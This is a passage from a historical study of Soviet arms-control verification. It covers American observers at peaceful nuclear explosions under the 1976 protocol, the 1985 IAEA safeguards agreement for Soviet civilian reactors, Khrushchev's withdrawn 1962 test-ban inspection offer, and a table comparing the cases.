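A neighbouring charge could also spoil the measurement if its shock reached the cable too soon. The protocol therefore required the charges to go off almost together. The longest delay allowed between two neighbours, in milliseconds, was the distance between them in metres minus ten times the cube root of the yield, all divided by six. For holes 150 metres apart and a yield whose cube root is about 4.9, this gives (150 − 49) ÷ 6, or about 17 milliseconds.

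These cables would measure only the charges that Moscow had declared. If Moscow had secretly buried a sixth charge nearby and fired it at the same moment, distant stations might not have distinguished it from the other 600 kilotons. The observers could therefore set up a local seismic network, with one station for each declared charge plus five more (ten in the example), at agreed places within about 15 kilometres of the charges.

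### Who could come and where they could go

The size of the team depended on its work. In the example, up to eight people could check the rock, and up to 15 could attend the explosion with both kinds of instrument. Robert Buchheim, former deputy head of the American delegation, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a typical visit would involve six to 15 people. He thought it would cost several hundred thousand dollars. The United States would pay for its observers' travel, food and lodging.

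The observers would enter the Soviet Union at an agreed port and take agreed routes to the places they were entitled to see. For a group of explosions totalling more than 150 kilotons, they could go beyond the holes and the project's buildings to other places within ten kilometres of a charge, an area of about 314 square kilometres, to confirm that the project was peaceful. Soviet staff could accompany the observers while they worked.

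The protocol gave observers many of the protections that diplomats enjoy. Soviet police could not arrest them, search their papers or enter their living quarters without permission. In return, the observers had to obey Soviet law unless it interfered with their work. Moscow would know their names in advance, but the protocol gave it no right to reject anyone.

The observers were not allowed to look inside the canister, read documents about the design of the explosive or examine the equipment that fired it, or to try to do so with instruments. The host was not allowed to put design documents where they would get in the observers' way, so Moscow could not, for example, have closed a building to them by leaving a secret drawing on the table. The US Navy had faced a similar problem on its ships in Antarctica.

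SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes a Soviet principle that verification should go no further than a treaty's specific terms require. The observers' rights followed this principle closely, allowing them to learn the yield of each charge, which the treaty limited, but not how the device worked.

The observers could not tell whether the device was a new weapon. Sayre Stevens of the CIA admitted this to senators in 1977, but said it made no real difference. The yield limit was the same for weapon tests, so Moscow could legally test the same device at its weapons test site.

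### Instruments that neither side trusted

The American electronics would have sat beside a Soviet nuclear explosive, so the Soviet government would have worried that the Americans might hide a sensor in them to learn about the explosive's design. The American government would have worried that Soviet technicians might tamper with the instruments to give a false yield.

The protocol dealt with both dangers by requiring two complete sets of equipment. Soviet officials would choose one at the port for use at the site. They could keep the other until 30 days after the explosion so that their experts could examine it. The Americans could not know which set the Soviets would choose, so a sensor hidden in only one set had an even chance of going to those experts. If the Americans hid sensors in both, the experts would almost certainly have one to examine. The chosen set would travel in its original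 sealed container, with Soviet seals added, and at the site it would stay in the observers' custody or in storage that both sides had agreed on.

The records had similar protection. Two recorders would run at the same time, and each side would receive a copy of all the data. A random draw would then decide which recorder the observers took home. Soviet experts could keep the other for up to 30 days to check whether it had stored anything it should not have.

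The observers could also choose to use Soviet instruments. Soviet staff would then install and operate them while the observers watched, and the observers would receive a copy of the data. This would have been cheaper and removed the risk of hidden American sensors, but it would have given the Americans less protection against a false reading.

The Americans would supply instant cameras. Soviet staff would take photographs when the observers asked, and take more if the observers were not satisfied. Each side would get a copy of every picture, and the cameras would go back into locked storage after use. Permitted subjects included the outside of the buildings, the rock samples and the engineers placing the charges.

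The results might not have become public, because the United States needed Soviet consent to publish Soviet data or the observers' own measurements. It could still issue a statement that did not reveal information belonging to the Soviet side, so other governments might have had to take Washington's word that an explosion had stayed within the limit.

The observers also had no power to delay or stop an explosion, which the host controlled. If they noticed something suspicious, Washington could raise it in a joint commission of the two governments, but the commission could only discuss it.

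### Fourteen years without a treaty in force

At the 1977 hearings, Senator Clifford Case asked whether the Soviet Union would ever carry out the kind of explosion that would bring in observers. Paul Warnke said he could not guess, but that he would prefer the Soviet Union to give up such explosions.

The 1976 protocol, which provided for observers, never came into force, largely because of American doubts about the 1974 treaty on weapon tests. The treaty on peaceful explosions could take effect only together with that treaty, which relied on monitoring from a distance, without observers. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), successive American administrations decided that such monitoring was not accurate enough and worried that the Soviet Union might already be breaking the 1974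 treaty's limit.

In the meantime, both governments informally kept to the 150-kiloton limit. American observers almost certainly never attended a Soviet peaceful explosion under the 1976 rules. Even if the protocol had been in force, they might never have had an automatic right to attend, since the largest explosions in Timerbaev's figures released 140 kilotons.

American and Soviet scientists eventually tried out the cable method together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They measured an American explosion at the Nevada Test Site on 17 August and a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans used a newer instrument called CORRTEX, which sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their reflections from the crushed end.

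The experiment took place three years after Gorbachev came to power, at weapons test sites, which the 1976 protocol did not cover. It is good evidence that the technique worked, but we can infer little from it about how Brezhnev's officials would have treated observers at a canal site.

Better information also weakened the American suspicions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that experts had lowered their estimates of the size of past Soviet tests because of on-site measurements, new methods of analysis and better knowledge of Soviet rock. By 1990 the committee could rule out any major violation of the limit, but it could not rule out a few slight ones.

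### The lower thresholds of 1990

On 1 June 1990, Gorbachev and George Bush, by then the American president, signed new protocols to both treaties. The protocol on peaceful explosions replaced the 1976 one and gave the other side rights at much lower yields.

| Right of the other side | 1976 protocol | 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site | Above 150 kilotons, or above 100 if both governments agreed | Above 35 kilotons |
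| Measure the yield with a cable | Groups above 150 kilotons | Above 50 kilotons, for single charges and groups |
| Set up local seismic stations | Groups above 500 kilotons | Groups above 150 kilotons |

For explosions above 50 kilotons, the other side had to choose between measuring the yield and carrying out an on-site inspection. The 1990 protocol also banned any group of explosions with a combined yield above 150 kilotons until the two governments had agreed on how to check it. Moscow could have fired the five charges in the example under the 1976 rules as long as it followed the procedures, but under the 1990 rules Washington could have blocked the project by withholding its agreement.

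The lower thresholds made it harder to disguise a large explosion as a small one. A charge in a big underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less than one packed tightly into a hole. Jack Ingley of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1977 that the United States had once fired a device of about a kiloton in a salt cavity. The tremor made it look 70 times smaller than it was.

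The 1976 protocol had left an opening for this kind of cheating. Moscow could have announced a 99-kiloton explosion, which observers would have had no right to attend, and secretly fired a 300-kiloton charge in a cavity that made it look about a third of its real size. To avoid an inspection under the 1990 rules, it would have had to make the same charge look like no more than 35 kilotons, less than an eighth of its real size. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that digging a suitable cavity would take years, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and still risk discovery.

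By this time American officials also worried about what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States. The committee warned that Soviet intelligence could use inspections to find out about American nuclear weapons, and complained that the government had not finished assessing the risk at the Nevada Test Site. The new protocol on weapon tests let the United States escort Soviet inspectors at all times, control their travel and search their baggage. It also required devices to stop the measuring instruments from collecting more information than they should.

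Bush sent both treaties to the Senate on 28 June 1990, and they came into force on 11 December, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes*. By then there were no explosions for observers to attend, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last peaceful nuclear explosion in 1988 and neither country has carried out another since.

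## The 1985 agreement to inspect Soviet civilian reactors

On 21 February 1985, Andranik Petrosyants, head of the Soviet committee for civilian atomic energy, and Hans Blix, director general of the IAEA, signed a voluntary-offer agreement in Vienna. Under such an agreement, a nuclear-weapon state opens some of its civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, although the NPT does not oblige it to. The Soviet agreement came into force on 10 June, and the IAEA carried out its first safeguards inspection in the Soviet Union in August.

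In 1967 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, dismissed the idea of admitting inspectors to some of the country's civilian plants. In 1982, while he was still in office, Moscow announced that it was willing to do so. By then Britain, the United States and France had brought voluntary-offer agreements into force, which left the Soviet Union and China as the only recognised nuclear powers without one.

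### Who chose the plants

The Soviet government drew up a list of plants, and the IAEA then chose which of them to inspect (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985*, 1985). The agency could pick any listed plant without Soviet consent, but it had no right to ask for one that Moscow had left off.

The preamble described the offer as covering "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors". It did not mention plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the facilities that can produce material ready for a bomb. Soviet officials could also leave out the reactors that had posed a practical difficulty in 1967. Timerbaev mentions, in explaining that year's refusal, that Soviet scientists were using some civilian research reactors for secret military work.

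Once the agency had picked a plant, the Soviet government had to report the nuclear material in it. If the agency chose a power station on 10 August, for example, the report was due by 30 September, in Russian, and had to cover all the material there at the end of August. The government also had to describe the plant's layout, the route the fuel took through it and how the staff measured and recorded the fuel. If Soviet officials thought some drawings especially sensitive, they could keep them in the country and let the agency's staff study them there.

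### What the inspectors could do

The inspectors had to use the same procedures as at similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons. They could examine the plant's records, measure the material themselves, check that the instruments worked and obtain duplicates of samples. They could bring their own equipment, but could attach seals or leave instruments in place only if the detailed arrangements for that plant allowed it.

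On a routine inspection, inspectors could see only the records and certain agreed places, mainly those where staff measured the material or the agency monitored it. If the agency thought it needed to see more, it had to consult Moscow. The inspectors could not operate anything or give orders to the staff.

The agreement also limited the time they could spend at each plant. The limit depended on a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is:

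effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

Ten tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent therefore counts as 10,000 × 0.03², or nine effective kilograms. The agency could make at most one routine inspection a year at a plant with five effective kilograms or less, which might include a small research reactor. At a larger reactor it could use up to 50 inspector-days a year, or two inspectors for 25 days each. The ceiling for a large plant handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium was at least 450 inspector-days, but the Soviet offer did not include such plants.

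The agency normally gave Moscow a week's notice of a routine inspection at a reactor, including the dates and the inspectors' names. It could make some randomly chosen visits to the larger plants without notice, though it was supposed to say roughly when inspections were likely. Soviet officials could accompany the inspectors as long as they did not delay them.

The Soviet government could also reject inspectors. The agency had to submit each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the government had 30 days to reply. It could later object to an inspector it had accepted. If repeated refusals hindered inspections, the agency's governing board could take up the matter.

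Each side paid its own costs. The agency also paid for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors wanted, and for unusual Soviet expenses if it had agreed to them in advance. The agency's budget was already too small. In 1985 it completed only about 73 per cent of the routine inspection work it had planned worldwide, according to *The Annual Report for 1985* (IAEA, 1986). The Soviet agreement called for spending no more than its purpose required.

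### Taking plants and material back

The Soviet Union could remove a plant from the list at any time without giving a reason. If the agency was inspecting the plant, Moscow had to say beforehand when the removal would take effect and how much nuclear material was inside. But the agreement set no minimum notice period, and in "exceptional circumstances" Moscow did not have to give advance notice. Safeguards on the material ended on the date Moscow named.

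Moscow could also keep a plant on the list and withdraw only its nuclear material. If it told the agency that it was withdrawing used fuel, it could have separated the plutonium and put it into warheads without breaking the agreement. In Czechoslovakia, safeguards were meant to detect the use of the same kind of fuel for a bomb.

The inspectors were therefore checking that nothing left the plant without the agency being told. In its report for 1985, the IAEA concluded that safeguarded material worldwide had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. But in a footnote about the nuclear powers' plants under voluntary-offer agreements, it said only that nobody had withdrawn material except as those agreements allowed.

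If the agency could not verify even this much, its board could tell Moscow to fix the problem and, if that failed, report the matter to the United Nations. The Soviet Union could veto action by the Security Council, so the main penalty would have been embarrassment.

The agreement was to last as long as the Soviet Union belonged to the NPT, though either side could end it on six months' notice if it decided, after consultation, that the agreement no longer served its purpose. Moscow hardly needed this right, because the agreement set no minimum number of plants and Moscow could have removed every plant from the list. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, and in January 2008 the IAEA published an additional protocol to it that had been agreed with Russia.

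### Novovoronezh and Moscow

At the end of 1985, the fifth unit of the Novovoronezh power station, south of Moscow, and the IR-8 research reactor at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow were the two Soviet plants under safeguards. The August inspection, presumably at one of them, took place about two months after the agreement came into force, once the two sides had finished negotiating the detailed arrangements for each plant.

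The agency's staff already knew Novovoronezh. The IAEA Bulletin's *Close-up on safeguards training* (1985), written jointly by Soviet officials and agency staff, describes courses that the Soviet government had run and paid for since 1979. Five courses had trained 74 people from 24 countries. The most recent, in June 1984, included a day at the Kurchatov Institute, a week at Novovoronezh and two days at a radiochemistry laboratory near Leningrad.

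The trainees carried out a practice inspection at the power station. They first checked a set of invented accounts for entries that did not match. In the fresh fuel store, they put a device called a neutron collar around fuel assemblies to measure the uranium inside. At the cooling pond, they measured the radiation from used fuel. They then compared their measurements with the accounts.

These trainees were guests with no right to return or to report a discrepancy, and Soviet officials decided what they would see. But by the time the Soviet Union signed the agreement, it had let foreigners with radiation detectors into a working nuclear power station several times. Its officials knew what an inspection would involve and what visitors were likely to learn, which probably made actual inspections easier to accept.

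The inspections covered very little of the Soviet nuclear industry. Only one of the Soviet Union's 51 operating power reactors was under safeguards. Its allies had far more under safeguards. The IAEA listed 19 power reactors in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary, though some were new or already closed. West Germany, whose nuclear work had worried Moscow most in the 1960s, had 24 on the list.

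### Compared with the Western agreements

No nuclear power had more than a handful of plants under safeguards at the end of 1985, but the kinds of plant differed.

| Country | Agreement in force | Plants covered, as the IAEA described them | Under safeguards at the end of 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | August 1978 | Those the IAEA designated | An enrichment plant, a plutonium store and a storage pond for used fuel |
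| United States | December 1980 | Those the IAEA designated | Two power reactors, a fuel factory and an enrichment plant |
| France | September 1981 | Those France submitted | A storage pond for used fuel |
| Soviet Union | June 1985 | Those the IAEA selected from a Soviet list | A power reactor and a research reactor |

The British and American agreements look more generous than the Soviet one in the IAEA's short descriptions, which probably exaggerate how freely the agency could choose what to inspect. Britain and the United States had both said in 1967 that they would exclude activities connected with national security. They could also take material back, as Moscow could, because the agency's footnote about withdrawals applied to all the voluntary-offer agreements.

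The governments differed more clearly in how much they offered. The American promise included plants that made or reprocessed fuel, while the Soviet Union offered only some of its reactors. Inspectors at the British and American enrichment plants also saw more sensitive technology than inspectors at Novovoronezh, who mostly counted fuel assemblies.

### What the offer was for

According to the preamble, the Soviet Union made the offer as "an act of good will", to encourage more countries to join the NPT and accept safeguards. Moscow probably also meant to answer the old complaint, which the preamble did not mention, that only countries without nuclear weapons had to admit inspectors. Moscow would find it harder to persuade more of those countries to sign the treaty if it remained one of the two nuclear powers that had made no such offer.

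The timing also helped. The members of the NPT met in Geneva from 27 August to 21 September 1985 to review the treaty, and by then the Soviet delegation could say that inspectors had already come. The Soviet Union may not have planned this, since the inspection talks had been going on for some time, but its officials had known for years that a review conference was due in 1985.

In the United Nations General Assembly later that year, a delegate from another country welcomed the Soviet agreement and a similar promise China had made in September, and took them as a sign that both countries had confidence in safeguards.

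The agreement only partly answered the complaint. Critics could no longer accuse Soviet diplomats of recommending inspections to others that their own government would not allow at all. But a West German company that disliked having inspectors in its power stations could point out that 50 Soviet reactors still had none. The underlying inequality also remained, because the Soviet Union could use its nuclear material for weapons and West Germany could not.

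The agreement did nothing for arms control. The NPT did not limit the number of Soviet weapons, so the inspectors had no limit to check, and they did not visit the sites where Soviet workers made warheads. The agency also had to keep what it learned confidential. It needed Soviet consent to publish even a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards, so other governments learned little about the Soviet nuclear industry.

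But the agreement did break with Moscow's old argument that inspection should match disarmament. In 1985 the Soviet Union let inspectors into plants it was going to keep, without giving up any weapons. It could accept this because the plants were civilian and it had chosen them itself.

### How much was Gorbachev's doing

Gorbachev came to power on 11 March 1985, less than three weeks after Petrosyants signed the agreement. Moscow had made the offer under Brezhnev, who died in November 1982. The talks continued under Yuri Andropov and then Konstantin Chernenko, who was still leader at the signing. Gorbachev's predecessors therefore decided to accept inspectors and agreed to the terms, during some of the worst years of the Cold War.

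Before the agreement could come into force, Gorbachev's government still had to tell the agency that it had met the requirements of Soviet law. It then had to hand over the list of plants, finish the talks on detailed arrangements and let the inspectors in. A reluctant government could have delayed any of these steps, but Gorbachev's completed them all by August.

No one can know whether Chernenko's officials would have moved as fast. They had let trainees measure fuel at Novovoronezh in June 1984, so there is no strong reason to think they would have kept the inspectors out. But the only evidence of how the Soviet Union treated real inspectors at its own reactors dates from after Gorbachev took over.

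## Inspections Moscow offered but never had to admit

In December 1962, more than twenty years before IAEA inspectors first visited a Soviet reactor, Khrushchev offered to let foreigners inspect the sites of two or three suspicious tremors a year on Soviet territory. In return he wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He withdrew the offer seven months later, before any inspections had taken place. Later Soviet governments offered inspections under other treaties, but negotiators had not finished those treaties by 1985, so these governments did not have to admit inspectors either.

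### Two or three visits a year

The visits would have settled doubts about underground tests. Distant seismic stations could record a small explosion, but scientists could not always tell it from an earthquake. Inspectors could go to the site and look for radioactive debris.

The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a yearly quota of inspections in 1959, before Britain and the United States proposed a number, according to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. By April 1961 the two Western governments wanted twenty inspections a year. That November the Soviet Union proposed a new draft treaty that provided for no inspections.

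Khrushchev then tried to replace inspectors with instruments. In a letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he accepted two or three unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", in the most earthquake-prone parts of the Soviet Union. He called this "mechanical control without men", although foreign scientists would still have visited the stations to collect the records and maintain the equipment. Kennedy replied in October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that he would need many more stations and a modest number of inspections.

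In early November Vasily Kuznetsov, Khrushchev's envoy in New York, discussed the number of inspections with Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator on the test ban. Dean gave his side of the conversation in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three inspections a year. Dean answered that the United States could go below its earlier minimum of twelve, but only to about eight or ten.

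When Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December, he seemed to think Dean had said between two and four inspections. Kennedy corrected him nine days later in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and said he had hoped Moscow would raise its own figure. Kuznetsov later claimed that Dean had offered exactly three. Dean denied this. He was defending himself, but he had taken an American colleague to the meeting and reported his figure to Washington.

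The Americans kept lowering the number of inspections they asked for. By April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were asking for seven. In a joint letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they told Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". They also mentioned a quota covering several years, so that a government could use more inspections one year and fewer the next. SIPRI adds that the Americans had an undisclosed fallback figure of six, and that a growing number of American experts thought three would be enough to deter cheating.

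### Why the gap was wider than the numbers

The two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was. In his memorandum, Khrushchev referred to "invitational" inspections, and Dean could not tell from it whether inspectors would have a right to come. Under the American plan, the host could not object to a visit until the year's quota had run out.

William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out the rest of the plan for Soviet diplomats in January 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* includes the paper he gave them. An official of the control system would certify which tremors remained unexplained, and the Americans and British would choose which of them to inspect. Their team would fly low over the area, search the ground and drill if necessary, while Soviet observers watched. In one version,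 half the team, including its leader, would be American or British, and the rest would come from countries not associated with either side.

The team could search 700 to 800 square kilometres, roughly a circle with a radius of 15 kilometres. In 1961 the Americans had asked for 500 at most, but they then expected 19 internationally staffed seismic stations in the Soviet Union. By keeping stations out, Moscow made each inspection more intrusive, because seismologists with fewer stations could not locate a tremor as precisely and inspectors would have to search more land.

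The Soviet diplomats would not say whether they accepted these procedures. Tsarapkin wanted to fix the numbers first, much as in 1958 he had wanted to ban tests before designing controls. He suspected the Americans of raising technical questions to push the numbers up. Foster feared that the two sides would agree on a quota and then find that the inspections could not take place. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*, Foster suggested that both sides might accept some number "x". Tsarapkin replied that the Soviet side had no "x", because it had already named the only numbers it would accept.

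Khrushchev and Kennedy also disagreed about where inspectors could go. Khrushchev implied that inspectors should visit only earthquake zones, which made some sense because a test there could pass for an earthquake. Kennedy answered that an unexplained tremor in a quiet region would be even more suspicious. He admitted that such a tremor might occur near a secret defence installation, but thought the two governments could make some arrangement for that.

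Neither quota would have covered many of the unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists had estimated that no more than 60 a year in their country would remain unexplained. Three inspections would have covered one in twenty of those, and seven about one in nine. A secret test would have been more likely than that to be inspected, since the inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors. But Foster pointed out that the Americans would have to save one inspection until almost the end of the year, so a quota of three would leave only two for the earlier months.

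In the January talks, the Americans wanted more black boxes, although SIPRI writes that the United States did not accept them. Foster named ten places in the Soviet Union where he would like to put one. The Soviet side thought three were enough, because it saw them only as a way to check that its own seismic stations were reporting genuine data. The Americans and British wanted to use them to help tell explosions from earthquakes. As concessions, Moscow gave the Americans a list of 73 Soviet stations, offered to send data from them to an international centre, and agreed to move two of the black boxes to suit Kennedy.

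On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would no longer accept even one inspection, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. He would still accept the black boxes. Harriman saw no point in arguing at length, because both sides were ready to agree to a ban without inspections that covered all tests except underground ones. They signed that treaty three weeks later.

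### A right to ask and a right to refuse

The three governments tried again for a complete test ban in 1977. Before the talks began, Gromyko hinted to the American ambassador that some inspection might be negotiable. A Soviet draft treaty had also provided for "voluntary" inspection, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*.

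In December the Americans asked about bringing back the yearly quota. Paul Warnke, by then the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told President Carter in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the Soviet delegation had repeatedly said it would not consider any compulsory inspection, including a quota. It would accept challenge inspections if the host could refuse them, and was willing to settle the inspectors' rights and duties in advance. This reversed Moscow's position in 1963, when it had offered a quota but avoided discussing procedures.

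Moscow seems to have been willing to make concessions for this. In November it had offered to suspend its peaceful nuclear explosions, and Igor Morokhov, who had run the programme, told the Americans that Soviet leaders expected some movement on verification in return. The year before, Moscow had agreed to observers at the largest of these explosions so that it could continue them.

The Americans gave up compulsory inspection on condition that no government refused a request arbitrarily. Warnke had warned that the treaty would be in danger otherwise, and the Soviet side accepted the principle. In May 1978 he discussed the wording with Andranik Petrosyants, the new head of the Soviet delegation. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* shows that Petrosyants disliked the phrase "arbitrary refusals" and suggested "insufficiently substantiated refusals".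 His wording was less insulting to the host because it implied weak reasons for a refusal rather than bad motives. Petrosyants later signed the 1985 agreement with the IAEA.

By 1980 the three governments had outlined a rule for inspections. If one of them had questions about an event on another's territory, it could request an on-site inspection, and a government that refused had to give its reasons.

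If American stations recorded a tremor in a part of Siberia that rarely has earthquakes, Washington would ask to send a team, and Moscow might answer that the place was too close to a missile base. The Americans would then have to decide whether to believe this and, if not, whether to leave the treaty. A government that had secretly tested a bomb could keep inspectors away from the site, but refusing would make others more suspicious. The Seabed Treaty worked similarly.

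The Soviets refused only compulsory on-site inspections, which the Americans had stopped insisting on, so the State Department's historians oversimplify when they say that the Soviets refused to allow on-site inspections. Other disputes remained, especially over seismic stations. Washington wanted stations of a new American design on Soviet territory and would let Soviet staff run them if it could be sure the data were genuine. Soviet technical experts were interested in the equipment, but their superiors worried about sovereignty. Petrosyants did not want to buy "a pig-in-a-poke" and proposed starting with existing stations.

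The British also resisted, because they did not want several of these stations on their soil. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, blames the collapse of the talks on changes of government in Britain and the United States. No treaty followed, so nobody could request an inspection and see how Moscow would respond.

### Missile figures and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union made another concession in the SALT II talks of the 1970s, though this one involved no inspection visits. In the first SALT talks, its delegates had refused to disclose or discuss weapon numbers until the two sides agreed on principles. Towards the end of SALT II, they handed over official figures for their heavy bombers and missile launchers. This was when Vladimir Semyonov said he had repealed four hundred years of Russian history, and that "maybe that's not a bad thing".

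American negotiators had pressed for the figures because they wanted an agreed starting point for later limits. They could compare the figures with their satellite photographs, but could not send anyone to count the launchers. The disclosure was still a real change for a government that had kept such numbers from its own diplomats, and Moscow carried it out, unlike its inspection offers.

Before 1985 the Soviet Union also accepted permanent on-site monitoring of the destruction of chemical weapons, under a proposed treaty banning their possession. The monitors would have stayed for as long as the work lasted, whereas Khrushchev had offered only occasional visits. But they would have watched Soviet workers destroy weapons that Moscow had declared, at places it had chosen. This was the kind of control Zorin had favoured in 1961.

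Vice-President Bush's plan would have made each country open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled sites to inspectors at short notice, so that they could look for hidden stocks. In the Soviet Union that would have included almost every factory, while many American chemical plants were privately owned. Moscow quickly condemned the plan and compared such schemes to the Baruch Plan and Open Skies. The two governments had not agreed on a treaty by 1985, so no monitors had gone to the Soviet Union.

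### Real offers or cheap ones

In SIPRI's account, Allan Krass shows that the record on verification is more mixed than Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, suggested in 1981. Haig, quoted by Shearer, said that Soviet unwillingness to accept verification had been the "critical obstacle" to arms control in the 1970s. Krass counted how many of the past arms control proposals in one collection included intrusive checks, such as on-site inspection.

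| Who made the proposal | Proposals in the collection | With intrusive checks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 20 |
| Soviet Union | 9 | 6 |
| Both together | Not given | 4 |

The United States clearly asked for inspection more often than the Soviet Union did, but two-thirds of the Soviet proposals included intrusive checks. This contradicts some American officials' claim that Moscow had never been willing to discuss on-site inspection. Krass found no significant change in how often either side proposed it between 1960 and 1980.

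He also warned that the count includes offers that governments expected the other side to reject. Some Soviet offers were part of plans for general and complete disarmament, which had no chance of success. In May 1961 Khrushchev called control posts for a test ban "merely spying organizations", but said he would accept any kind of control if the West agreed to his disarmament proposals (the State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*). He could safely promise this because the West was not going to agree. The Americans also thought about who would be blamed. Three weeks before the Moscow talks of July 1963, Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that he wanted the Soviets to bear the responsibility if the talks failed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer*.

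The 1962 quota could have been another offer that Moscow made at little risk. Foster told Tsarapkin that the Soviet government had known from the beginning that two or three inspections would not be enough for Washington. If Foster was right, Khrushchev could look reasonable without expecting to admit any inspectors. His diplomats' refusal to discuss procedures fits this explanation, because Moscow could have used the unsettled details to block inspections even if the Americans had accepted his number.

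But if Khrushchev thought Dean had mentioned two to four inspections, he expected the Americans to accept his offer. Kennedy told Adenauer that the misunderstanding had offended Khrushchev. Khrushchev also refused to go above three, though if he had been certain of rejection, he could have offered five and embarrassed Washington more. And he went further than Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had expected. In July 1962 Thompson predicted that Khrushchev would allow one or two inspections a year at most, and probably none (State Department). The offer was probably sincere, though it is hard to know how much the inspectors could have done.

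An older Soviet proposal may have been sincere too, but the Americans did not test it. In May 1955 Moscow suggested international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. The American delegate welcomed this as a reversal of Soviet policy, but the United States soon broke off the talks and later withdrew its own earlier proposals.

Khrushchev suggested similar posts in July 1963, at the same meeting where he withdrew his offer of test-ban inspections. He said he would admit Western inspectors if the West admitted Soviet ones. When Harriman asked whether the posts would cover missile bases, Khrushchev said no. Inspectors posted at a railway junction would have stayed at a place both sides had agreed on, while the quota of test-ban inspections might have let the Americans choose where in the Soviet Union to go. In 1977, Moscow refused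 to consider such a quota again.

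## What the accepted cases had in common

Between 1946 and 1985, Moscow agreed to eight arrangements that let foreigners check or watch its activities or those of its allies. The table lists them by date, along with the test-ban inspections that Khrushchev offered in 1962 and later withdrew.

| Case and place | Military value of what visitors could see | Breadth of access | Reciprocity | What Moscow gained | Who could inspect | Did anyone come? |
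|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military missions in East Germany, from 1946 | High: the Soviet army in the field | Free travel outside closed areas | Soviet teams toured West Germany | A view of Western forces | British, American and French officers | Yes, constantly |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Low | Any station at any time | Equal rights | Secure stations and a say in the continent's future | Observers from other treaty countries | Yes, in at least five seasons |
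| Missiles leaving Cuba by sea, 1962 | High, but the missiles were going home | Counting covered missiles from alongside | None | An end to the quarantine | The US Navy | Yes |
| Moon, 1967 | None yet, as there was no Soviet base | Stations and spacecraft, after notice | An explicit condition | A treaty covering all of outer space | Representatives of other parties | No |
| Seabed, 1971 | Low for Moscow | Looking from outside, with entry only by agreement | Equal rights | A ban on American nuclear weapons fixed there | Other parties | No known case |
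| Reactors in Eastern Europe, from the early 1970s | Low | Declared civilian plants | None on Soviet soil | The same checks on West Germany | The IAEA | Yes |
| Large peaceful explosions in the Soviet Union, 1976 | Limited: the yield but not the device | The site and its surroundings, under detailed rules | Equal rights | Permission for large group explosions | American observers | No |
| Civilian reactors in the Soviet Union, 1985 | Low | Plants on a Soviet list | Britain, France and the United States had similar agreements | An answer to the charge of double standards | The IAEA | Yes, from August 1985 |
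| *Withdrawn offer:* suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, 1962 | Possibly high | Two or three visits a year | Equal quotas | A complete test ban | Western inspectors | No |

### Harmless places and distant ones

Antarctica is the best evidence that Moscow accepted inspection where inspectors would see little of military value. The observers who visited Vostok and Mirny probably learned nothing that would have helped anyone attack the Soviet Union.

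Low military value made inspection easier to accept, but it does not fully explain which inspections Moscow accepted. Officers of the missions in East Germany spent decades watching the army that would have led any Soviet attack on Western Europe. In 1962 Soviet crews rolled back the canvas over nuclear missiles so that American sailors could photograph them. Yet in 1967 Gromyko would not discuss inspections of civilian power stations, where visitors would mostly have counted fuel.

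The Soviet Union also seems to have been more willing to accept inspection outside its own territory. In the 1970s an IAEA inspector could count Soviet-supplied fuel at a reactor in Czechoslovakia but not at one in the Soviet Union. The agency and its methods were the same, so this is the closest the table comes to a controlled comparison. It is imperfect because Soviet civilian and military nuclear work overlapped, while Czechoslovakia had no weapons programme for an inspector to discover.

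The test-ban offer of 1962 and the treaty of 1976 suggest that Moscow did not rule out all inspection on Soviet territory. But neither brought any inspectors into the country, and before March 1985 every inspection under these arrangements took place outside it. Moscow was not solely responsible for this, since the United States had not ratified the 1976 treaty.

### Narrow rules and equal rights

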